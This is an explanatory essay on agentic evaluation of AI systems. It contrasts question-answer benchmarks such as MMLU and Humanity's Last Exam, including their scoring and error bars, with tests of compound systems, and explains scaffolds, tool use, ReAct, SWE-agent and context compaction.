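# Agentic evaluation: what it is and how it differs from question-answer benchmarks

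## How a question-answer benchmark works

A question-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer, that researchers use to measure what an AI model knows or can work out. The percentages published with a new language model have traditionally come from such benchmarks. In agentic evaluation, a newer practice, researchers give an AI system tasks it can complete only by acting, for instance by editing files or operating a website. Much of the vocabulary and most of the statistics used in agentic evaluation come from question-answer benchmarks.

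In this field, a model is a trained neural network that turns input text or images into output. Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. This whole process, from input to finished text, is one model call. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one call and incorrectly on the next.

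The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It appears to remember a conversation only because the software around it resends the earlier exchange with each call. By itself, a model can only return output. It can write a command that deletes a file, but the file is not deleted unless another program runs the command.

People run evaluations to support claims about models. In *Best Practice*, its guide for third-party testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide first why they are testing and then exactly what they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe three reasons for testing in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*: a developer wants to know whether retraining broke something, a user wants a ranking, and a scientist wants to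 know where the field stands. They think the scientist's conclusions are the least well supported, because there is no accepted way to define "reasoning" or "world knowledge" even in humans.

### One question, from prompt to score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced the multiple-choice benchmark now known as MMLU. One of the high-school mathematics questions in the paper is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with four options: (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22, (D) 23. The answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Simply subtracting 25 from 100 gives option A, which is wrong.

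A script first builds the prompt, the text that goes into the model. The prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then gives the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Answer:" so that the natural next token is a letter. The script may also put up to five solved questions from the same subject before the new one. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or zero-shot if there are no solved examples.

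To get an answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens A, B, C and D and took the highest as its answer, without having it write any text. If B got 0.6 and A got 0.3, the prediction was B. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, although El Filali and Bedar warn that it can inflate the score of a model that happens to suit the benchmark's prompt structure. It also gives the model no room to work through the problem before choosing a letter.

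Models that reason at length need a different procedure. The model writes freely, and a program then extracts the answer, commonly by searching the text for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. If the pattern is strict, the program marks a correct answer wrong when the model states it without the letter, for example by writing only that the list holds seventy-six numbers.

The rest is bookkeeping. The script compares the extracted letter with the key, B, and records a score $s_i$ of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Accuracy is the share of items whose extracted answer equals the reference answer:

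$$\text{accuracy} = \bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A model that matches the reference answer on 800 of 1,000 questions has an accuracy of 80%. If each question has four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

### How precise is 80%?

Hardly anyone cares about those particular 1,000 questions. They stand in for all the questions of that kind that somebody could have asked, and a different thousand would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds his statistics on this idea: he treats the benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool and asks how far the observed average may lie from the pool's true average. For right-or-wrong scores the standard error is

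$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the honest statement of the result is "somewhere between 77.5% and 82.5%".

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. For a score of 80% on HumanEval, a Python coding test with 164 problems, it is 3.1 points. For the same score on MMLU's full test set of 14,079 questions, it is about a third of a point. But some MMLU subjects, such as college chemistry, have only around 100 questions, which raises it to 4 points, so a five-point difference between two models on one of these subjects can easily be noise.

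### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions scored at chance level. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts in each field would reach about 89.8%. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and a test can no longer rank strong models when they all get nearly every question right. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, now lists even MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, among the legacy tests on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

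Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. About 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest use the other common format, a free answer with a reference, in which the model must produce its own answer and match a short known one. For example, one question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail.

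Free-form answers are harder to match to a reference answer because one correct answer can take many forms, such as a fraction or a decimal, or two equivalent trigonometric expressions. Phan and colleagues therefore used a second model, o3-mini, as a judge. They gave it the question, the response and the reference answer, and instructed it to extract the final answer and decide only whether it matched the reference, without attempting the problem. Because the judge is also a model, it can make grading mistakes.

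The early scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. A free-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. Some 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% at the start. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In September 2026 the exam's organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Scores published that autumn were 80.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 72.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 71.3% for Gemini 4 Neon. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the set of questions changed.

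The leader's score almost exactly matches the worked example above, 80% on 1,000 items. Its eight-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is about four standard errors of the difference, which is statistically significant by the usual standards. The gap between second and third place is only 0.9 points. Each of those two scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so if the two models are treated as separate experiments, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, more than twice the gap.

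Miller recommends a better method, comparing the models question by question. Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points. That is still more than the gap, so the scores don't show that the second-place model is better than the third. Such ties are common. The re-analysis that accompanies *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for evaluations, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in a public comparison were not statistically significant.

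### What the design takes for granted

A benchmark score relies on assumptions, including that the answer key is correct and will stay correct. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in a biology, chemistry and health subset. The key is presumably right in some of those cases, but near the top of the scale, a difference of a few points may partly reflect whose opinion went into the key.

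A fixed answer key also limits which questions a benchmark can include. The exam's reviewers were instructed to reject questions that required a proof or an explanation, because such answers have no single form to match. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns more generally that automating grading can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they set out to measure.

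The standard-error formula also assumes that questions are independent, which is untrue of many benchmarks. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them. When Miller recomputed the standard error for one such test, DROP, with a method that allows for these clusters, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It roughly doubled for MGSM, which repeats the same grade-school problems in many languages. In both cases the score stays the same but is much less certain than it appeared.

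People rarely state the remaining assumptions because they are so basic to the format. Each item has one input and one output. The model gets all its information at the start and answers once. It cannot look something up, notice a mistake from its consequences, or try again. Its answer does not edit a file, refund a customer, or change anything else in the world. A tester can therefore run the 1,000 questions in any order, or all at once, because the answer to one question cannot affect another.

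### Same model, different score

All this makes a question-answer benchmark about as controlled as a test of a language model can be, but the score still depends on choices unrelated to the model itself.

The prompt is the most obvious of the things that affect a score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them. The standard error on a test that size is about 0.4 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the six-point gap. Solved examples give the model real help, but El Filali and Bedar point to large shifts from formatting details that no human test-taker would notice, such as the spacing between tokens or a missing marker at the start of the text.

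Temperature can also change the score. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to certainty across the questions. At normal temperature, the model averages 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above one half, and it scores 75%. Phan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero where they could, but o1 and o3-mini could only be run at temperature 1, so their table of results mixes the two settings.

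Increasing the number of samples, which is how many times the model answers each question, also reduces the variance of the average score. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two samples per question instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it.

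A tester who takes several samples also has to decide what counts as success, and this choice changes the score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. They reached 100% when one success among the allowed tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to get every repeat and every variant right. Which score matters depends on the use. Someone who can check the answers and retry may care about the 100%, while a company that wants to automate a payment step should look at the 85.8%.

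Kelly and colleagues kept to single questions and answers so that their results would reflect the model and not the tools or software around it. That is the format's great strength, and for many years it left out little, because these systems mostly just answered questions. Systems built around models now search, run code, read the result and decide what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and an early mistake changes everything that follows. Six of the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index give the model tools, which are functions outside it that it can call, such as a terminal. Those six carry 70% of the index's weight, while HLE-Diamond carries 10%. Phan and colleagues cautioned that a high score on their exam would not alone suggest that a model could do research autonomously, and a benchmark that ends at the first answer cannot test that ability.

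## The definition and its borderline cases

An agentic evaluation tests a compound AI system (the system condition) on environmental tasks (the task condition). A test has to meet both conditions to qualify.

The task condition follows *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems*, a work-in-progress paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, which describes agentic evaluations as involving "complex tasks requiring environmental interaction, as opposed to knowledge-based question-answer benchmarks". An environment is the external state that a system observes and changes during a test, such as a file system, a website or a simulated customer's account. A task is environmental if completing it requires observing and changing that state, and not only returning an answer. "Refund order 1182" is an environmental task, because returning text does not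 by itself move the money. "How long do customers have to claim a refund?" is a question, at least if the policy is in the prompt. A task's difficulty does not affect whether it is environmental. Renaming a file is a very easy environmental task, while Humanity's Last Exam is a question-answer benchmark, even though most professors would be unable to answer parts of it.

That contrast concerns only the task. But a model can only return output, so a task that requires action also tests at least a program that carries out the model's commands. The system condition makes explicit that the score applies to the model together with whatever let it act.

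### Compound systems, pipelines and agents

The term "compound AI system" comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), an essay first published on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. The essay defines it as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, which may be repeated calls to a model, external tools, or retrievers (programs that search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model). This definition is broad enough to include two calls to the same model with a line of code between them. Such systems were already common when the essay came out. Zaharia et al.'s colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval, and 30% chained several steps together.

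Zaharia and colleagues give four reasons for building compound AI systems. One is that engineering can improve results more cheaply than training. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems. Tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many solutions from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. The example is based on Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, filtered and scored them, and matched the 85th percentile of human contestants.

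Another reason is that a model's knowledge stops at its training data. A retriever can supply newer facts, or limit the answer to files that a user may open. Developers also want control, and a filter on the output is easier to trust than training that was meant to remove a behaviour. The last reason is cost. A single model has a fixed quality and price, but a programmer waiting for a code suggestion wants something cheap and fast, while somebody with a legal problem might pay a few dollars for a correct opinion instead of a few cents for a doubtful one.

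The control logic of a compound system, as Zaharia and colleagues call it, determines which step comes next. Developers can write it in ordinary code, which makes the system a pipeline. AlphaCode 2, for example, runs its generating, filtering and scoring steps in the same order every time. Developers can also let the model decide, as in the ChatGPT Plus of 2024, where the model chose when to open the web browser or run Python code. An agent is a compound system of this second type, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one.

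Some researchers use the term more loosely. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat "compound AI systems" and "AI agents" as synonyms in their opening sentence. The difference between a pipeline and an agent matters considerably to testers, because a developer can list a pipeline's steps before the test but not an agent's. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, therefore take the whole trajectory, the ordered record of everything the system did, as the unit of behaviour.

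The system condition requires only a compound system, so a test can count as an agentic evaluation even if the system is not an agent. Suppose a script has a model label each incoming email and then moves the email to the matching folder. The system is compound, and the task is environmental because the mailbox changes, so a test of the script meets the definition. Such cases seem to be rare, because few tasks that need many unforeseen steps can be scripted in advance, and nearly all the systems in published agentic evaluations are agents.

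### The definition in symbols

The ICML paper includes a formalization of its own. The notation below is a separate and simpler one, not a standard in the field. Its parts follow the glossary and checklists in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers. Write the tested system as

$$S = (M, C, U, B)$$

where $M$ is the model, $C$ is the scaffold, $U$ is the set of tools and $B$ is the budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs it in a loop, offers it tools and carries out its actions; OpenAI and many others call it the harness. The budget is the set of limits on a run, in tokens, steps, attempts, time or money. A task is

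$$\tau = (e_0, x, g)$$

with a starting state $e_0$ of the environment, an instruction $x$ and a success test $g$. In the refund example, $e_0$ is a shop database in which the customer has paid for order 1182, $x$ is the request to refund it, and $g$ is a check that the database now holds one refund of the right amount and is otherwise unchanged.

Running $S$ on $\tau$ produces a trajectory $\omega$ and leaves the environment in some end state $e_T$. The success test then returns 1 or 0. The result can differ from run to run, so the quantity of interest is the expected success over runs:

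$$p(S,\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(\omega, e_T)\right]$$

For a pass-or-fail test this is just the probability that a run succeeds. Testers can only estimate it, by running the task several times and taking the share of successes. Three successes in five runs give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is very little information about that one task. Averaging over many tasks helps, and the benchmark score is

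$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(S,\tau_i)$$

A question-answer benchmark is the special case in which the environment is empty, the system makes one model call without tools, and $g$ compares the model's output with a reference answer. The score is then the model's expected accuracy.

The score is a function of $S$, and $M$ is only one part of $S$. Two testers who put the same model into different scaffolds, or give it different budgets, are estimating different quantities, so their scores may differ.

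People differ on what they count as part of the tested system. OpenAI lists the budget separately from the system, which makes no practical difference as long as a report gives both. Whether the scaffold is part of the system matters more. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), a blog series on the infrastructure for testing agents, the environment consists of tasks, harness, verifier, state and configuration, so it includes the scaffold. This suits reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts and everything outside the model is part of its environment.

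Counting the scaffold as part of the test is less convenient for interpreting scores. If two laboratories run one model in two scaffolds, this division implies that they are giving the same model two different tests, whereas including the scaffold in $S$ means that they are giving two systems the same test. The second description is more useful for predicting what a product will do, because a model needs some kind of scaffold to work on a file system. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests for AI, avoids the choice by taking the "agent-in-environment" as the unit of analysis. The formula is compatible with that, since $p$ depends on the system and the task together.

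The notation also suggests a practical check for the task condition, which is to give the system only the instruction, without access to $e_0$. If a sufficiently knowledgeable answerer could still pass, the task is a question. If passing would take luck or a memory of that exact task, the task is environmental.

### Testing the four combinations

A tester can evaluate either a model alone or a compound system, using either a question or an environmental task, which gives four combinations. Besides MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, the table below includes SWE-bench and GAIA. SWE-bench consists of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that each require a change to the project's code. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant. The answers are short and factual, but finding them usually takes some browsing, file reading or calculation.

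| | Question | Environmental task |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | GPT-3 on MMLU, one call per question | Empty, because a model alone cannot act; the SWE-bench baseline of 2023 comes closest |
| Compound system | Gemini on MMLU with 32 samples; Humanity's Last Exam with tools | Agentic evaluation, for example a coding agent on SWE-bench; GAIA is at the edge |

Testing GPT-3 on MMLU is a plain example of question-answer benchmarking. Humanity's Last Exam without tools belongs in the same category. Phan and colleagues used a second model to judge the answers, but that model is part of the success test $g$, not of the system being tested.

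Google's results for Gemini on MMLU show how much a compound system can raise a question-answer score. As Zaharia and colleagues describe it, the system sampled 32 answers to each question, each with written-out reasoning, and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used an answer the model gave without reasoning. The system scored 90.04%, while the same model with five solved examples in the prompt scored 83.7%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in that simpler set-up, which is 2.7 points above Gemini's score there but 3.6 points below the compound system's score. Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate for human experts is just below 90.04% and well above 83.7%.

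It is unclear how much of Gemini's six-point gain came from the voting, because the two set-ups also differed in whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The test was not an agentic evaluation, because the system had no environment to observe or change and its control logic was a fixed voting rule.

Retry programs are a less obvious case. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran several elaborate coding agents on the Python test HumanEval and compared them with their own very simple programs. One of these, called "warming", asked the model for a solution, ran it against the example tests supplied with the problem, and on failure asked again at a slightly higher temperature. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best agent architecture, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues call their programs "baseline agents", but in stricter terms they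 are pipelines, because ordinary code controls when to try again. HumanEval with retries belongs with Gemini's 32 samples, because each problem requires only the text of a function, which a good programmer could write without running anything, even though the retry program runs code and reacts to the result.

Humanity's Last Exam with tools is the reverse case, in which an agent takes a question-answer test. Developers often publish two scores for the exam, one of them with a search engine and a Python interpreter available. With these tools, the system may take dozens of steps to search, read, compute and revise its answer, which makes it an agent by almost any definition. But an expert could still answer the questions from memory and reasoning, and the grader still compares the final answer with the reference. The result is useful as a measure of how well an agent answers exam questions,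 but the exam does not meet the task condition. Search also adds a contamination risk that the version without tools does not have, because the solution to a published exam question may well be on the web. OpenAI's definition of contamination covers answers that a system can find by browsing during the test, as well as answers in the training data.

The cell for a model alone on an environmental task should be empty. The original SWE-bench baseline of 2023 does not belong there, even though the task was to repair a real codebase and success depended on whether the repaired code passed the project's tests. A script put the bug report and a selection of files into a single prompt, and the model wrote one patch, a text that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The testers' software then applied the patch and ran the tests. The model could not open another file, try out its fix or correct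 a mistake. It answered a long question, and the testers marked the answer with a program instead of a reference text. The runs in which a search program chose the files did not strictly test a model alone, because a retriever followed by one model call is already a small pipeline.

Later systems worked on the same bug reports with a terminal, so they could look through the project, edit it, run tests and revise the edit repeatedly. For them, SWE-bench is a task performed in an environment. The same dataset can therefore serve as a question-answer benchmark or an agentic evaluation, depending on how the testers present it, and the benchmark's name does not show which kind of test produced a score.

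GAIA is the hardest benchmark to classify. An NVIDIA blog post on evaluating agents lists it under agent evaluation with SWE-bench and WebArena, which tests tasks on websites. But GAIA's grader only compares a short final answer with a reference, as in any question-answer benchmark. The reason to include GAIA is that the instruction alone is usually not enough to produce the answer. If the answer depends on a figure in an attached spreadsheet, general knowledge won't supply it, and the system has to open the file. Opening the file changes at least the state of the system's own browser or working folder. That change counts because the task condition concerns what the task requires, not what the grader checks.

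GAIA only narrowly meets the condition. Kapoor and colleagues also tested pipelines on HotPotQA, whose questions each draw on several Wikipedia articles. The pipelines sent queries to a search index, and the score depended on whether they retrieved all the right articles. The queries did not change the index, so the task requires observation without change and fails the condition. GAIA is only slightly different, and anyone who thinks that the changes must be part of the goal would class it as a question-answer benchmark. In a few cases the answer will also be in the model's training data, and then the grader cannot distinguish a system that found the answer from a model that remembered it.

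### Rival definitions

OpenAI defines an agentic system as one that can work through a task over multiple steps, using tools, keeping track of state and acting in an environment. This definition largely overlaps with the two conditions, but it describes only what the system can do. A system with these abilities is still agentic while it answers MMLU questions, so the term doesn't specify whether a test uses those abilities.

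The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also defines agentic evaluations by the system being tested. It says they assess how AI agents perform, including in tool use and long tasks, and it defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and works out independently how to reach its goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a similar description in its account of the network's joint testing exercise on agents. By this definition, Humanity's Last Exam with tools counts as an agentic evaluation, but the email script does not.

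Drawing the line there makes practical sense. The Network wrote its guide for automated tests of models and left out agentic evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the set-up of the sandbox (the isolated computer in which an agent can do no damage). A tester who lets a system use Python on an exam question faces most of those questions too. The system condition may therefore be enough for deciding which advice to follow, but the task condition is needed to conclude from the score that a system can get things done.

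Kapoor and colleagues decline to add another definition. They point out that under the traditional one, an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it, a thermostat is an agent. They prefer to treat "agentic" as a matter of degree, and sort the factors that raise the degree into three clusters:

- Environment and goals: a system is more agentic if it operates in a more complex environment, with a wide range of tasks, long time horizons or unexpected changes, and if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
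- User interface and supervision: it is more agentic if people can instruct it in natural language and it acts on their behalf with little oversight.
- System design: it is more agentic if it uses tools or planning, and if a language model drives the control flow.

The cluster on environment and goals corresponds roughly to the task condition, and the one on design to the system condition. Supervision has no counterpart in the two-condition definition, which matters to a company deciding how much to delegate. Most people would call an assistant that issues refunds by itself more agentic than one that asks a manager before each payment, but the two could get the same score on a set of refund tasks if the test supplies a manager who agrees.

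*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also treats agency as a matter of degree and surveys the field along five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a continuum too, but they add a level that the other definitions lack, the deployed system, above the model and the agent. A deployed system is made up of agents and human operators in an organisation. Some behaviour appears only at that level, so even a flawless agentic evaluation of a single agent would not test it.

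### Does the label matter?

Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that forcing agreement on a definition of "agentic AI" would achieve little. They report on an October 2025 workshop at the Brookings Institution, where over 40 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry had no agreed definition to work from. Some definitions centre on tool use and others on the ability to perceive, plan and act. A few require continual learning, which would exclude many current agents because their models don't change between runs. What people call a system has no effect on what it can do, so Tabassi and colleagues would rather ask which functions it can perform, how it might fail and what its use leads to. They also worry that a definition fitted to today's technology would tie evaluation to ideas that soon go out of date.

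This argument is largely right about systems, since deciding whether to call a refund assistant an agent doesn't establish whether it is safe. The argument is weaker when applied to tests. Finding out which functions a system can perform requires testing it, and the kind of test determines what the result is evidence for. A reader who sees only "SWE-bench" next to a percentage doesn't know whether the system ran code. A reader who assumed that Gemini's 90.04% came from a single model call would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which of two models was stronger. A clear label would help prevent such mistakes about capability, which is what Tabassi and colleagues want people to look at.

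Brookings concedes part of this elsewhere, noting that measurement, and the policies that depend on it, can be harder to ground without an accepted definition. The workshop report relies on a similar distinction when it lists the problems that agents add to ordinary language-model testing.

The objection still holds where the label would have consequences. If a regulator attached legal duties to "agentic evaluations", developers and lawyers would soon be arguing about whether opening a spreadsheet changes an environment. The regulator would do better to specify the properties that matter, such as which tools the system had and how long it ran without supervision, and to leave the word "agentic" out of the rule.

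## The scaffold: how a model is made able to act

A tested system $S = (M, C, U, B)$ has four parts, and only the model $M$ has to be a neural network. The scaffold $C$ is ordinary software, the tools $U$ are functions the scaffold can run, and the budget $B$ is a few settings. Developers can change all three without retraining the model, and in one well-known case such changes raised a model's score more than ninefold.

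### The loop, step by step

Wolfe, in *Agent Evaluation*, describes an agent as a model using tools in a loop, which takes only a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = system prompt + tool descriptions + task
repeat
    context     = assemble(history)     # shorten it if it has grown too long
    output      = call_model(context)
    action      = parse(output)         # find the tool call in the text
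    observation = run_tool(action)      # or an error message, if the call is invalid
    history     = history + output + observation
until action is "finish" or the budget has run out
```

The history starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by descriptions of the tools and the task. In each round, the scaffold assembles the context, which is the text the model receives in that call. The model returns text, and the scaffold searches it for a tool call. If it finds one, it runs the tool in the environment and appends the result, called the observation, to the history. The loop ends when the model calls a "finish" tool or the run reaches a limit. The evaluation framework, a separate program such as Inspect that starts and records the runs, then applies the grader. People often call both the scaffold and the evaluation framework a "harness".

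Suppose a folder contains a file `price.py` and two tests. The function `total(prices, discount)` should take a percentage off a bill, but it subtracts the discount as a plain amount. The task is to make both tests pass without editing them, using only a terminal and the finish tool.

| Step | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One passes. The other uses prices of 20 and 30 with a discount of 10, expects 45 and gets 40 |
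| 2 | Print `price.py` | The line `return sum(prices) - discount` |
| 3 | Change the line to `return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)` and rerun the tests | Both fail, with totals of −900 and −450 |
| 4 | Change it to `return sum(prices) * (1 - discount / 100)` and rerun the tests | Both pass |
| 5 | Finish | None, because the run ends |

One test passed at the start by luck, because its prices add up to 100 and 10% of 100 is 10. The edit in step 3 is wrong because it treats 10 as a fraction. A system limited to one model call might have submitted that edit and failed. Here, the fourth call produces a better edit because the scaffold has added the negative totals to the context.

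Small changes to the scaffold would have changed the outcome. The run would have failed with a limit of three steps. If the scaffold had kept only the first line of each test report, the model might have learned that both tests failed but not that the totals were negative, which was the best clue to the mistake.

### ReAct: writing the reasoning down

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop its best-known early form. At step $t$, the agent has a context made up of all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far:

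$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The model picks its next action from a set $\mathcal{A}$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context. ReAct enlarges the set to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of all language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, called a "thought", is added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, but it doesn't change the environment or produce an observation. Between steps 3 and 4 of the example, a useful thought would be that the discount is a percentage and must be divided by 100. A model keeps nothing between calls, so it loses any conclusion it doesn't write down, unless it reaches the same conclusion again in the next call.

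Yao and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM-540B, a Google model, by putting a few hand-written example trajectories into the prompt. In ALFWorld, a text game about chores in a simulated household, ReAct succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% when the thoughts were removed from the same examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

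Acting did not help on HotPotQA, the Wikipedia questions, where ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% for reasoning without search. Yao and colleagues read 200 of these trajectories to find out why. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures of reasoning without search and none of ReAct's, but ReAct made more reasoning errors, often because it got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

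*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains. It attributes them to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can affect performance. Yao and colleagues' own results partly support this. The 71% in ALFWorld came from the best of six sets of examples, while the average was 57% and the worst 48%. But even the worst set beat the best run without thoughts, so the choice of examples probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The objection also matters less for current reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer.

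### Tools and the interface

A tool call is only text in an agreed format. Wolfe describes how this works for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. The system prompt lists each tool's name, purpose and parameters. To use a tool, the model writes a special opening marker, the tool's name and arguments, and a closing marker. When the closing marker appears, the software interrupts the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. Some agents have no tool built for the program they need, so they work from screenshots and use mouse clicks and key presses instead.

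The choice of tools can matter a great deal. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) treats language models as a new kind of computer user that needs its own interface. A programmer can quickly skim a thousand lines of output, but every line takes up space in a model's context and may distract it. *SWE-agent* therefore adds a small set of commands to the ordinary Linux terminal. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. A search lists its results if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise suggests a narrower query. The edit command replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the result. A linter, which checks code for errors, rejects edits that would break the syntax.

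With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, more than nine times the 1.31% that the same model resolved with the non-interactive, single-call method of the original SWE-bench baseline. The best earlier result was 3.8%, from Claude 3 Opus with that method. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus resolved 10.46%, so it fell behind GPT-4 Turbo after leading it in the non-interactive set-up.

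Only part of this gain came from the new interface. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% without interaction, 11.0% with a plain terminal and 18.0% with SWE-agent. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from letting the model act at all, and the rest from giving it better tools. Each solved task also cost about 13 times as much with SWE-agent as without interaction ($1.67 versus $0.13).

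Yang and colleagues then changed parts of the interface one by one. Without the edit command, the score on the Lite subset fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. When the viewer showed whole files instead of 100 lines, it fell to 12.7%. Surprisingly, agents did worse with a search tool that displayed results one at a time, as many text editors do, than with no special search tool (12.0% versus 15.7%). They tended to step through every match until they ran out of money or context. A score of 18% on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points, so some of the smaller differences could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the drop from removing the edit command.

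Instructions are part of the interface too. SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration. Removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points with the special tools and 3.7 points with the plain terminal, which is consistent with the idea that simple tools need less explanation. Wolfe recommends that instructions also cover strategy, and quotes developers whose agent tried to build an entire app at once and ran out of context halfway through.

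### Memory and compaction

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in during one call. Models also recall information less accurately as the context grows, well before the window is full, which Wolfe calls "context rot". The scaffold therefore has to select what to keep in the context.

Compaction means shortening a long context while keeping what the task needs. Wolfe describes three forms:

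- Summarization: a model writes a summary of the run so far, and the agent continues in a fresh context that starts with it.
- Clearing tool results: the scaffold deletes the output of old tool calls but keeps the record that they took place.
- Note-taking: the agent writes notes or a to-do list to a file, and reads them again when it needs them.

SWE-agent used a simple version of the second method, reducing every observation except the last five to a single line. When it kept the full history instead, its score on the Lite subset fell from 18.0% to 15.0%, even though GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window had room for many steps.

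Compaction can also remove something important. If a summary of the price example included only "one test fails", the expected total of 45 would be lost. The agent could recover it by rerunning the tests, which would take another step. On a task with hundreds of steps, the agent may not be able to tell from the summary that anything is missing.

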